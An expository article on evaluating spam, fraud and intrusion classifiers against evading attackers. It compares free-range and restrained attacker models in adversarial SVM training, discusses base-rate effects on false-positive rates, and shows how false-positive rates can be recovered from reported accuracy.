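# Free-range and restrained attackers in classifier evaluation: rationality, limits on modification and false-positive rates

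## Classifiers, attackers and false alarms

A spam filter is a classifier, a rule learned from labelled examples that sorts items into classes. Fraud detectors, malware scanners and intrusion detectors do the same with card payments, files and network traffic. Each has two classes, malicious items that it should flag and innocuous items that it should let through. Attackers lose money when their malicious items are flagged, so they change what they send. For example, a spammer whose messages are blocked can misspell words typical of spam or add words common in ordinary mail.

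Designers usually check a classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one collection of examples into a part for training and a part for testing. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that this predicts future performance only if future items come from the same distribution as the collection. That condition fails when a spammer rewrites messages to suit the filter. Most learning methods tolerate some random noise, but Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, observe that attackers disguise the very items the classifier would otherwise catch, which is different from adding noise. Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *Adversarial Data Mining*, also distinguish the problem from concept drift, the unintended change in data over time, because an attacker picks the changes that raise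 its own payoff.

Rewriting an email now takes little effort. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, estimated that language models wrote at least about 51% of the spam in a large commercial collection by April 2025, with spammers using them mostly to polish the English and produce several versions of one message. This doesn't prove that the spammers intended to evade filters, but rewording alone can make a filter less accurate. In tests reported in *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Gmail's spam filter correctly classified 96.83% of a set of original emails, and 94.33% and 88.00% of two rephrased sets.

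### A linear filter and its training

To sort a message, a filter turns it into a list of numbers called features. One feature might count how often the word "meeting" occurs. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users, using just under 290,000 features drawn from the text and headers.

Write x for the list of features. A linear classifier holds a weight for each feature, in a list w, and a constant b. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the products (the sum is written w·x), and flags the item when

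w·x + b > 0.

Words typical of spam get positive weights and words typical of innocuous mail get negative ones. Changing an item from x to x + δ changes its score by w·δ, so a spammer can bring almost any message under the threshold by adding enough words with negative weights. Lowd and Meek call this a good word attack. To measure how vulnerable each filter was, they rescaled its weights so that the median spam message it caught scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Any list of added words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the caught spam through. In one of their filters, a single feature had a weight of −0.63, nearly two thirds of that sum.

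Training means choosing w and b. Give each malicious example the label y = +1 and each innocuous one y = −1, so that y(w·x + b) is positive whenever the classifier is right. The hinge loss of an example is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)).

It is zero when the example lies on the correct side with a score at least 1 away from the threshold, and it grows in a straight line from there. A malicious message with a score of 2 costs nothing. One with a score of 0.4 costs 0.6, even though the filter flags it, and one with a score of −1 costs 2. A support vector machine (SVM), in its linear form, is the classifier whose w and b minimise

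½‖w‖² + C × (the sum of the hinge losses over the training examples).

The first term, half the sum of the squared weights, keeps the weights small. The designer sets C, which determines how heavily training errors count relative to this term.

Small weights also help against evasion, since the attacker gains less from each unit of change. Lowd and Meek tested this on their maximum entropy filter, a linear classifier trained with a different loss. When they penalised large weights more strongly, each good word attack needed 60% to 100% more words. They expected an even stronger penalty to make the filter less accurate on unmodified mail.

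### Error rates and base rates

Three measures recur throughout the literature on these classifiers:

- The false-positive rate is the share of innocuous items that the classifier flags.
- The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the classifier flags.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier sorts correctly.

If p is the malicious share of the items, the correct decisions consist of the malicious items flagged and the innocuous items let through, so

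accuracy = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate).

Anyone who knows p and two of the three measures can work out the remaining one. For the false-positive rate, the rearranged identity is

false-positive rate = 1 − (accuracy − p × detection rate) / (1 − p).

This is useful because many experiments on attacked classifiers report accuracy and leave the false-positive rate out.

Raising b makes the filter flag more spam and more legitimate mail, so the detection rate and the false-positive rate both rise. Lowd and Meek held the false-positive rate at 10% to compare their filters fairly, and justified this high rate partly by arguing that users mislabel mail. They also tried 5% and found the filters easier to attack, as one would expect, since a spam message needs less change to get past a more lenient threshold.

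Suppose a filter with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate scans 10,000 messages, 1% of them malicious. It flags 99 of the 100 malicious messages and 99 of the 9,900 innocuous ones, so half of its alarms are false. Its accuracy is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99, the same as that of a filter that never flags anything.

Arp and colleagues, in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), use nearly the same case to illustrate the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of reading error rates without asking how rare the malicious class is. The quantity that the fallacy hides is precision, the share of alarms that are true:

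precision = p × detection rate / (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

When p is tiny, this fraction depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, while raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 instead lowers it to about 2%. Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to the alarms at that point.

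The same error rates can be excellent in one setting and useless in another. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of filters for text-message spam, grades a filter as "Perfect" when it flags under 1% of innocuous messages and misses under 1% of spam. That grade is fair when half of the messages are spam, but if only 1% are, about half of the alarms from a filter that barely earns it are false. The share of false alarms can be even higher when a summary score looks good. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) tested detectors for attackers who hijack cloud computers to mine cryptocurrency. On one dataset with few attacks, the tree-based detectors scored about 0.97 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate, averaged with each class weighted by its size, yet about 57% of the events they flagged were false alarms.

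### Two gaps in the standard measures

Cárdenas and Baras (2006) argued in *Evaluation of Classifiers* that security researchers had borrowed their measures from fields that do not deal with rare attacks or opponents, and that these measures fail to handle either.

On rarity, they complain that designers treat false-positive rates of 0.01 or 0.001 as small, and that few people have any intuition for whether 0.001 is much better than 0.005. They recommend plotting the detection rate against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate curve for each plausible value of p, because the designer seldom knows p in advance. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) offers a more modest remedy. Publishing the class counts beside the two rates would often make a comparison interpretable.

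Their second complaint is that an average over a fixed test set leaves out the attacker's reaction. They propose judging a classifier by its result against the worst attack that a stated class of attackers could mount. In their simplest example, the attacker controls only p. An intrusion detector has a detection rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 50%, and an operator decides how far to trust it. An operator who always follows the alarms errs half the time if attacks never come, while one who ignores every alarm errs whenever an attack comes. The best policy is to follow the alarms with probability 4/5 and ignore them with probability 1/5, which holds the chance of error at 2/5 whatever the attacker does. The example also shows a weakness of accuracy as a measure, because p appears in the identity and an attacker can therefore change a classifier's accuracy by attacking more or less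 often, without altering any item.

Both gaps were still common well after 2006. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences. They found that more than half used performance measures at least partly unsuited to the application, and that more than half gave an inadequate account of the attacker.

### What the attacker may change, wants and knows

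An adequate account has to settle three matters, which both Cárdenas and Baras and Biggio and colleagues ask the designer to write down separately.

Limits on modification restrict how many items the attacker may change, which features, and how far, given that a malicious item must still work afterwards. A free-range attacker may move every feature within a set fraction of its valid range, while a restrained attacker may move features only part of the way towards an innocuous target.

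Attackers also differ in what they want. An attacker may want to get as many items as possible past the classifier, to earn as much as possible after paying for its changes, or to make the classifier perform as badly as possible. Here, a rational attacker chooses its changes to maximise its payoff, which is the gain from evasion minus the cost of the changes.

The last is what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, made with little or no knowledge beyond the ability to submit queries, with a range of grey-box attacks in between. Lowd and Meek's results show how much knowledge can matter when nothing else varies. A spammer who guessed good words from public text had to add 112 words to get half of the caught spam past their naive Bayes filter, which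 weighs each word independently, and 149 to get it past their maximum entropy filter. When the spammer could find the best words by sending about 62,000 test messages to the first filter and about 69,000 to the second, the numbers fell to 29 and 9.

The first two assumptions are easy to confuse. An attacker confined to small changes may still do all the damage that those changes allow, and an attacker free to change anything may stop early because each change costs money. Zhou and colleagues justify their restrained model by arguing that a malicious item loses value when it moves too far. That is a point about payoffs, but they build it in as a limit on movement, as Kantarcioglu and Xi state explicitly when describing the same work. The model leaves out the attacker's payoff, which amounts to assuming that the attacker's gains rise with the classifier's losses until the attacker reaches the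 limit.

That assumption makes the contest zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The natural response is a minimax classifier, trained to do as well as possible against the most damaging permitted change. The alternative is to give each side its own payoff. A spammer wants messages delivered, while the filter's owner wants spam stopped and innocuous mail left alone, and a delivered message may benefit the spammer more or less than it harms the recipient. Cárdenas and Baras describe the tradeoff between the two approaches. A zero-sum evaluation gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance that holds even if the attacker has some other aim or makes mistakes. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the attacker's motive, but does need to set the right limits on modification, because the bound holds only while the attacker stays within them. The evaluation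 is also pessimistic, and Kantarcioglu and Xi reject minimax solutions as a general answer for that reason. An evaluation with separate payoffs can be more realistic, but if the designer has misjudged the attacker's aim, the classifier may do worse in use than the evaluation predicted.

The models compared here concern evasion, in which the attacker changes malicious items after training so that the classifier does not flag them. NIST separates this from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. The two can overlap in practice, because a filter's owner who retrains on recent mail is training on messages that spammers wrote with the filter in mind. Lowd and Meek found that such retraining brought both filters back to roughly the amount of spam they had blocked before the attack. But the spammers in that test kept using the old word list, and Lowd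 and Meek expected the real outcome to depend on which side adapts faster.

The attacker can change only malicious items, so evading a fixed classifier lowers its detection rate but does not change its false-positive rate. If spammers cut the detection rate in the 10,000-message example from 99% to 50%, the 99 false alarms remain, the true alarms fall to 50, and accuracy drops only from 99% to 98.51%. The false-positive rate changes when the designer responds by shifting the threshold or retraining the classifier to expect disguised items, and the size of the change depends on what the designer assumes the attacker will do.

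## Two limits on what an attacker may change

Zhou and colleagues express that assumption as a limit on movement, with a free-range and a restrained version. Let x_ij be the value of feature j in malicious item i, and δ_ij the amount the attacker adds to it. Both versions bound δ_ij separately for each feature, so one feature is enough to compare them. Suppose this feature runs from 0 to 10, with a malicious item at 8 and innocuous items near 2.

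### The free-range bound

A free-range attacker needs to know only the valid range of each feature, from xmin_j to xmax_j. Its changes must satisfy

C_f(xmin_j − x_ij) ≤ δ_ij ≤ C_f(xmax_j − x_ij),

where the designer picks C_f between 0 and 1. At C_f = 0 nothing moves, and at C_f = 1 the attacker can put the item anywhere in the range. In between, it can cover the fraction C_f of the distance to either end. With C_f = 0.9, the item at 8 can fall by 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, to 0.8, or rise by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, to 9.8. That is an interval 9 units wide, and it would be 9 units wide wherever the item started, because the distances to the two ends always add up to the whole range. The interval also extends past the innocuous items, so a disguised item can end up looking less malicious than ordinary innocuous ones do.

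The designer chooses the range. For a bell-shaped feature, Zhou and colleagues suggest the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles, which have 1% of the data below and above them respectively, so that a few extreme items don't stretch the range. If a malicious item already lies above xmax_j, however, the upper limit on its change is negative, so the attacker has to move it inwards even if they would rather leave it alone. A designer can avoid this by clipping extreme values to the range before training.

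### The restrained bound

Moving an item that far would often make it useless to the attacker. A thief who keeps purchases on a stolen card small enough to resemble the owner's gives up some of the profit. Kantarcioglu and Xi describe an intruder who copies sensitive data out of a network and slows the download to avoid detection. Stopping the download altogether would certainly avoid detection, but the intruder would then get no data.

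A restrained attacker therefore has a target for each item, x^t_i, which resembles innocuous data, and moves the item only part of the way there. The bound is

0 ≤ (x^t_ij − x_ij)δ_ij ≤ C_ξ (1 − C_δ |x^t_ij − x_ij| / (|x_ij| + |x^t_ij|)) (x^t_ij − x_ij)².

It is easier to read after dividing through by the gap, x^t_ij − x_ij. The change must point towards the target or be zero, and it can cover at most this share of the gap:

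share = C_ξ (1 − C_δ |x^t_ij − x_ij| / (|x_ij| + |x^t_ij|)).

In the example the target is 2, so the gap is 6, the two values sum to 10, and the ratio is 0.6. With C_ξ = 1 and C_δ = 1, the share is 0.4, so the item can move by 2.4, from 8 to 5.6. With C_δ = 0.5, the share rises to 0.7 and the item can reach 3.8. With C_δ = 0, it can reach the target, but no setting takes it past that.

The two constants range from 0 to 1. Raising C_δ weakens the attack, while raising C_ξ strengthens it. Zhou and colleagues added C_ξ for data in which the classes nearly touch, where even C_δ = 1 allows much larger moves than an attacker needs. Setting C_ξ = 0.5 with C_δ = 1 cuts the largest move in the example from 2.4 to 1.2. They advise varying one constant and fixing the other at 1.

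The target represents what the attacker knows about innocuous data. It can be the average innocuous item, a real one, or an artificial one generated from the attacker's estimate of the innocuous distribution. Zhou and colleagues used the average innocuous item in their experiments and report similar results with randomly chosen real ones. They note that the target may be a rough guess or, if the attacker has seen the training data, very accurate.

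Either bound can also differ between features. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* gives the example of a malware author who cannot alter features essential to the malicious payload. A designer can represent this by setting C_f or C_ξ to 0 for those features alone. Identifying such features may matter more than choosing between the two bounds, because a feature the attacker cannot change keeps its full value as evidence under either.

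### Training against the worst permitted move

The adversarial support vector machine, or AD-SVM, is the classifier that Zhou and colleagues train against these limits. One derivation covers both.

If the attacker adds δ_i to malicious item i, the item's hinge loss becomes

max(0, 1 − (w·x_i + b) − w·δ_i).

The attacker wants to maximize this loss. For given w and b, that means making w·δ_i as small as the limits allow. Innocuous items don't move, so their losses don't change.

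Because both bounds limit each feature separately, the attacker can solve the problem one feature at a time. Let d_ij be the furthest it can lower feature j of item i, and r_ij the furthest it can raise it. For the free-range attacker,

d_ij = C_f(x_ij − xmin_j) and r_ij = C_f(xmax_j − x_ij).

For the restrained attacker, whichever of the two points towards the target equals the share times the size of the gap, and the other is zero. The attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight as far as it can and raises every feature with a negative weight as far as it can. The item's score then falls by

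t_i = Σ_j [max(w_j, 0) d_ij + max(−w_j, 0) r_ij].

Suppose a standard SVM is trained on one malicious item at 8 and one innocuous item at 2. If C, the weight on training errors, is high enough, training gives w = 1/3 and b = −5/3, so the two items score 1 and −1 and the threshold lies at 5. A free-range attacker with C_f = 0.9 lowers the malicious item's score by 7.2/3 = 2.4, to −1.4, and the classifier labels it innocuous. A restrained attacker with C_δ = 1 lowers the score by only 0.8, to 0.2, and the classifier still flags the item. With C_δ = 0.5, the restrained attacker lowers the score by 1.4, to −0.4, and the classifier labels the item innocuous.

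The designer now has to choose w and b to keep the total worst-case loss small. The problem contains the product of w and δ_i, both unknown at this stage, which makes it awkward for standard solvers. Zhou and colleagues remove the product by duality, which replaces one optimisation problem with another that has the same best value. The new problem has non-negative variables u_j and v_j whose difference is w_j. Many pairs have the right difference, so a weight of 0.5 can be written as 0.5 − 0 or 0.7 − 0.2. But a larger pair never makes the sum of u_j d_ij + v_j r_ij smaller, and the smallest pair makes it exactly t_i. A solver minimising the loss therefore finds the right value without a separate step for the attacker.

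The complete problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i

over w, b, ξ, t, u and v, subject to these constraints:

- For every item, ξ_i ≥ 0 and ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + t_i.
- For every malicious item, t_i ≥ Σ_j (u_j d_ij + v_j r_ij). For every innocuous item, t_i = 0.
- For every feature, u_j − v_j = w_j, with u_j ≥ 0 and v_j ≥ 0.

ξ_i is the worst-case hinge loss of item i. The objective is a convex quadratic and all the constraints are linear, so this is a convex programme and any locally best solution is also the best overall. Zhou and colleagues give each item its own u and v, but one pair per feature is enough because the same split of w is best for every malicious item.

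The table shows the results for the two-item example when the designer trains against different attackers. C is again high enough to rule out training losses wherever possible.

| Attacker assumed in training | Values reachable from 8 | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 1 | 5.6 to 8 | 3.8 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 3.8 to 8 | 2.9 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 4 to 9 | 3 |
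| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.8 to 9.8 | None (w = 0) |

Each threshold lies halfway between the innocuous item and the lowest value that the malicious item can reach. An innocuous item at 3.5 passes the first two classifiers but is flagged by the next two. These false positives occur as soon as the classifier goes into use, even if no attacker disguises anything.

### When the attacker can go anywhere

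The last row of the table has no threshold because the attacker can move the malicious item below the innocuous one. Giving the feature a negative weight doesn't help, because the attacker would then raise the item to 9.8. In this example, the free-range AD-SVM stops working once C_f exceeds 0.75, the value at which the attacker can move an item from 8 to 2.

When C_f = 1, the failure extends to classifiers with many features. The attacker moves every feature with a positive weight to its minimum and every feature with a negative weight to its maximum. The features' ranges form a box, and these values are its lowest-scoring corner. Every malicious item ends up there, so the classifier must give that corner a positive score to flag any of them. Every other point in the box scores at least as high, so the classifier then also flags every innocuous item in the box.

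Training may not even produce a classifier that flags everything. Let s be the corner's score. Every malicious item has a worst-case loss of at least 1 − s, and every innocuous item, since it scores s or more, has a loss of at least 1 + s. The total loss is therefore at least twice the size of the smaller class, whatever s is. Setting all the weights to zero achieves that total and also makes ‖w‖² zero, so this is the best solution. The outcome then depends only on b. The classifier flags everything if most of the training data is malicious, and nothing if most of it is innocuous. To get a classifier that flags everything from mostly innocuous data, a designer has to give missed malicious items extra weight in the loss.

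For smaller values of C_f, each malicious item moves the fraction C_f of the way to the corner, so that

worst-case score = (1 − C_f) × original score + C_f × lowest score in the box.

At C_f = 0.5, a malicious item stays flagged only if its original score is further above zero than the corner's score is below zero. This is a demanding test because the corner combines the most innocuous-looking value of every feature, and few real items would have them all.

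Some features lose their value long before the whole classifier fails. When the classes are equal in size, a word typical of spam gets a positive weight roughly as long as the average spam message still contains more of it than the average innocuous message after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Words typical of innocuous mail can become useless at very low values of C_f. Suppose such a word appears 0.3 times in the average innocuous message and never in spam, and its maximum is 3. Once C_f exceeds 0.1, the spammer can add more of the word than the average innocuous message contains, so the filter gains nothing from counting it.

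A more flexible classifier would not solve the problem at C_f = 1. A curved boundary could flag the lowest corner and still let innocuous items through, but the attacker would then move to where the innocuous items are. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, proved a general version of this for a learner that knows the distribution of innocuous items and nothing about the malicious ones. A learner is effectively in that position when an attacker can turn any malicious item into anything, because examples of past attacks then don't help predict future ones.

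The learner assigns each possible item a probability of rejection. The false-positive rate is the average of these probabilities over innocuous items, and it must not exceed a tolerance α. An average cannot be lower than its lowest term, so at least one item that occurs in innocuous data has a rejection probability of α or less. An attacker who knows the rule and can send anything will send only that item, so the detection rate is at most α. The learner can guarantee a detection rate of α by giving every item that could be innocuous a rejection probability of α, and no rule does better. With a tolerance of 1%, even the best rule misses 99% of attacks. If the learner may not randomise, it misses all of them, because any fixed rule with a false-positive rate below 100% always accepts some innocuous item, which the attacker can copy.

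When the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, the two cancel in the formula for precision and leave p, so a flagged item is no more likely to be malicious than one picked at random. This happens at C_f = 1, where no classifier can do any good. The free-range model covers every possible attack on the data only at that setting, and only for features that stay within their ranges, although Zhou and colleagues say it is general enough to cover every attack.

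El-Yaniv and Nisenson also require that the attacker's distribution Q differ from the innocuous distribution P by at least a set amount. They show that the measure of difference must be chosen carefully, because the limit has to rule out the attacks that matter. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q becomes huge if Q makes even one innocuous item extremely rare, so an attacker can satisfy the requirement that way and otherwise choose Q freely. Swapping P and Q in the formula gives a requirement that does constrain the attacker.

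The restrained model fails in the same way at its most extreme setting. Suppose that C_ξ = 1, C_δ = 0 and the target is the average innocuous item, so that every malicious item can reach it. Because the hinge loss is convex, the average loss of the innocuous items is at least the loss at their average. The lower bound on the total loss therefore holds again, with s now the score of the average innocuous item, and the best weights are again zero. A restrained AD-SVM is still safer, because the malicious items reach the innocuous average only at this setting, whereas in the example the free-range attacker reaches it at C_f = 0.75 and can move past it.

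### How the restrained limit depends on zero

The ratio in the restrained formula divides the gap by |x_ij| + |x^t_ij|, the combined distance of the item and its target from zero, so it depends on where zero lies. Adding 100 to every value of the feature leaves the gap at 6, but the ratio falls from 0.6 to 6/210, or about 0.03. With C_δ = 1, the attacker could then cover 97% of the gap instead of 40%. Subtracting 5 from every original value puts the item at 3 and the target at −3, which makes the ratio 1 and the share 0. Many designers subtract the average from each feature before training an SVM, which could accidentally prevent the modelled attacker from changing the feature at all. The free-range bound depends only on distances within the range, so shifting the values doesn't affect it.

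The zero case matters most for word counts. If a feature is at zero and its target is not, the ratio is 1, and at C_δ = 1 the feature cannot move at all. This rules out adding an absent word to a message, which is how the good word attack works. Removing words is nearly as hard. If a spam message uses a word five times and the average innocuous message uses it 0.05 times, the share is about 0.02, and the attacker can cut the count by only about 0.1. A real spammer could remove the word entirely by misspelling it. A filter trained against this attacker would therefore keep relying on the words that spammers can change most easily.

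Lowering C_δ below 1 lets the spammer increase a feature that is at zero. The spammer can add a share C_ξ(1 − C_δ) of the target's count, which is half when C_δ = 0.5 and C_ξ = 1. If C_δ stays at 1, changing C_ξ makes no difference because the share remains zero. C_δ therefore looks like the better constant to vary for data with many zeros.

The formula has two smaller problems. Zhou and colleagues write that the permitted change gets smaller as the item and its target get further apart, but often only the permitted share of the gap gets smaller. With C_δ = 1 and a target of 2, an item at 10 can move by 2.67, while an item at 8 can move by only 2.4. The bound also allows any change when an item's feature already equals its target, because both sides are then zero. Zhou and colleagues separately require that the change be no larger than the gap, which would fix this, but they leave that condition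 out of the training problem. In the problem as written, one such item is enough to force the feature's weight to zero. Defining d_ij and r_ij directly, as above, avoids this.

### A cap in place of a payoff

Both bounds limit what the attacker can do but leave out its payoff, as Kantarcioglu and Xi acknowledge. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2019) say in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that the restrained model penalises irrational changes, but the training problem contains only the limit and no penalty for the attacker.

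Changes inside the limit carry no penalty, so the modelled attacker always goes as far as it can. With the threshold at 5 and C_δ = 1, it moves the item from 8 to 5.6, where the classifier still flags it. A rational attacker who faced a penalty for changes would have left the item at 8. If the threshold were 7, the rational attacker would stop just below 7, while the modelled one would still go to 5.6 because the hinge loss keeps rising. The model rules out changes outside the limit however much the attacker would gain, although an intruder after a very valuable file might well accept a much slower download. Explicit penalties can represent all of these cases, but the designer then has to estimate them.

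### Deleted features and small perturbations

A designer can also cap the number of features that change instead of the distance they move. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) let an opponent set up to K features of each item to zero and change nothing else. The feature at 8 could then drop to 0, further than a free-range attacker with C_f = 0.9 could move it. The worst attack for the classifier deletes the K features that contribute most to the correct decision, so t_i becomes the sum of those K contributions. Duality again turns the problem into a convex quadratic programme, which they call FDROP. They point out that K needs a limit because an opponent who could delete every feature would leave nothing to classify.

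Deletion covers a spammer who removes telltale words but not one who adds good words. It also applies to both classes: FDROP guards against deletions that make innocuous mail look like spam and deletions that make spam look innocuous. It is therefore less biased by design than the AD-SVM towards flagging more mail.

Globerson and Roweis trained FDROP on 50 of the 4,601 emails in SpamBase, a public dataset, and it made fewer errors than a standard SVM even when they deleted nothing from the test emails. They suggest that the SVM had overfitted the small sample or that the data had changed over time. They report only total error, not how many innocuous emails each filter flagged. In a test on handwritten digits, they deleted 50 pixels at random from each image of a 4 or a 7, and FDROP did best when it assumed about 25 deletions. Random deletions do less damage than the worst ones, so the best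 K was lower than the true number. By the same reasoning, a designer who expects clumsy attackers should probably choose a C_f below the distance those attackers actually move their items.

Research on image classifiers has mostly used a different limit, the norm-bounded perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defines it as any change δ whose size, measured by the norm ‖δ‖_p, is at most ε. With p = ∞, the limit applies to the largest change in any one feature, so ε = 1 lets the item at 8 move anywhere from 7 to 9. With p = 2, it applies to the straight-line distance. For a linear classifier, the largest possible fall in score is then the same for every item. It equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights for p = ∞, and ε‖w‖_2 for p = 2. Under the free-range and restrained bounds, the largest fall depends on where the item starts.

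Training against a small perturbation is therefore much like penalising large weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact equivalence for training data that no linear classifier can separate perfectly. If an opponent can move the items by a combined distance of at most c, the minimax classifier minimises the sum of the ordinary hinge losses plus c times a norm of w. For straight-line distances, that norm is ‖w‖. A standard SVM therefore already has some protection against small changes, which fits Lowd and Meek's finding that good word attacks needed more words when the penalty on weights was stronger.

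Xu and colleagues also argue that giving every item its own worst-case change makes classifiers overly conservative, because it assumes that all the worst cases happen at once. The AD-SVM makes this assumption for the malicious items. The objection is strong for random noise but weaker here, since a spammer who has found a good disguise can use it on every message. It becomes somewhat stronger when many attackers send the malicious items and only some of them disguise theirs.

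Small perturbations are a poor match for most security problems. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers will tolerate obvious cropping or a film of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight, so the changes can be large. Similarly, malware can look like anything as long as it still does its job. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity and Computer Vision* (Xi, 2021) notes that disguised items in security often follow a very different distribution from the training data, whereas attacks on images make minor changes to the images.

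The norm limit is still useful as a minimum standard. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call resistance to changes within this limit necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they consider even this problem largely unsolved. They are mainly concerned with neural networks, which have no simple formula for the worst change like the one for a linear classifier.

All four limits start from a particular item and restrict how it may change. They suit an attacker who must deliver one specific message or program. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish this attacker from a spammer who wants to get any suitable content through the filter. Such a spammer can write a new advertisement from scratch, and how much it differs from last month's spam may have little to do with how well it sells.

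## Tests on spam data and the false-positive rates behind them

Zhou and colleagues tested whether training against these limits helps once malicious items change. They compared both versions of the AD-SVM with a standard SVM and a one-class SVM, which learns from examples of a single class.

The tests used four datasets. Two are synthetic, each with two normally distributed features. The classes are well separated in the first and overlap in the second.

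The third is Spambase, which has 57 features per email. *Handling Imbalanced Datasets Through Optimum-Path Forest* (2022) lists 1,813 spam and 2,788 non-spam emails, so 39.4% are spam. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999) page, the non-spam emails came from filed work and personal mail, so the word "george" and the area code 650 are signs that an email is not spam.

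The fourth dataset contains 350,000 web pages. Many are web spam, which *Local case-control sampling* (2013) describes as pages meant to manipulate search engines. Zhou and colleagues used a version with 254 features that count the single bytes on each page.

Zhou and colleagues set aside half of each real collection for testing. They trained on random samples from the other half, using 10% of the emails (about 230) or 2% of the web pages (3,500), and averaged the results over ten runs. The standard SVM misclassified about 12% of the unmodified emails, while the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists about 7% as a typical error rate on Spambase. The difference is probably due mainly to the small training sample.

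To simulate an attack, they paired each malicious test item with a random innocuous one and moved every feature the same fraction of the way towards it:

δ_ij = f_attack (x⁻_ij − x_ij),

where x⁻_i is the innocuous item. At f_attack = 0 nothing moves, and at f_attack = 1 the malicious item becomes a copy of the innocuous one. For a linear classifier the effect on the score is simple:

new score = (1 − f_attack) × original score + f_attack × score of the innocuous item.

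If a spam message that scores 2 is paired with an innocuous message that scores −1, the spam message's score drops to 0.5 at f_attack = 0.5, and the filter still flags it. At f_attack = 0.7, the score drops to −0.1 and the message gets through.

Zhou and colleagues say they chose an attack that matches neither training model, to avoid biasing the results. But the attack is considerably closer to the restrained model. Its random targets average out to the average innocuous item, the target they used to train the restrained AD-SVM. The free-range AD-SVM also had to prepare for moves past the innocuous items, which the test attack doesn't deliberately make.

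### Synthetic data

On the well-separated dataset, the standard SVM made no errors without an attack, but its accuracy fell to about 0.75 at f_attack = 0.5 and to 0.50 at f_attack = 0.7. At f_attack = 0.7, the free-range AD-SVM with C_f = 0.5 had an accuracy of 0.930, and the restrained AD-SVM with C_δ = 0.3 had an accuracy of 0.954. Without an attack, their accuracies were 0.996 and 0.994.

These results are close, yet Zhou and colleagues conclude that the restrained model works much more consistently. That conclusion depends largely on the results at extreme settings. With C_f = 0.9, the free-range AD-SVM scored 0.500 whatever the attack, while with C_δ = 0.1, the restrained version scored about 0.88 at every attack strength up to 0.7. But these settings are not equally pessimistic, because only C_f = 0.9 can let the modelled attacker go well past the innocuous average.

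The score of 0.88 also means that accuracy falls by 12 percentage points when nobody attacks. The errors were probably not missed malicious items, because a stronger attack would have made those more common, and accuracy stayed the same as the attack grew. The classes are equal in size, so if all the errors were false positives, the classifier flagged about 24% of innocuous items. Alternatively, training may have failed in about a quarter of the 100 runs and produced classifiers that gave every item the same label.

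On the second dataset, the restrained AD-SVM hardly differed from the standard SVM. At f_attack = 0.5 it scored between 0.717 and 0.721 for every value of C_ξ from 0.1 to 0.9, against 0.714 for the standard SVM. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the classes being hard to tell apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because a free-range AD-SVM with C_f = 0.3 scored 0.807 against 0.715 on the same data. However, its accuracy without an attack was 7 points lower.

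The likelier cause is that they fixed C_δ at 1 and varied only C_ξ. Setting C_δ to 1 rules out any move between values of opposite sign, whatever C_ξ is. Their plots of this dataset are roughly centred on zero, so many malicious values probably had the opposite sign to the innocuous average. The five models they trained were therefore, in effect, very close to a standard SVM.

Two other results fit this explanation. On web spam, where byte counts are never negative, C_ξ made a clear difference even though C_δ was again 1. On the first synthetic dataset, with C_ξ fixed at 1 and C_δ varied, the permitted share for values of opposite sign is exactly 1 − C_δ. The best setting was C_δ = 0.5 at f_attack = 0.5 and C_δ = 0.3 at f_attack = 0.7, as one would expect if the attacker assumed in training moved about as far as the one in the test.

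### Recovering false-positive rates from accuracy

Zhou and colleagues report only accuracy. Their most severe attack nevertheless makes it possible to work out the false-positive rate. At f_attack = 1 each malicious item is a copy of a random innocuous one, so on average the classifier flags both classes at the same rate, F. With p again the malicious share,

accuracy = pF + (1 − p)(1 − F), and therefore F = (accuracy − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

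Evasion does not change a fixed classifier's false-positive rate, so F applies at every attack strength. The identity for accuracy then gives the detection rate at each strength.

The method works only if the classes differ in size, because when p = 0.5, accuracy at f_attack = 1 is 0.5 for any F. This matches the results on both synthetic datasets, where every classifier scored 0.500 at f_attack = 1.

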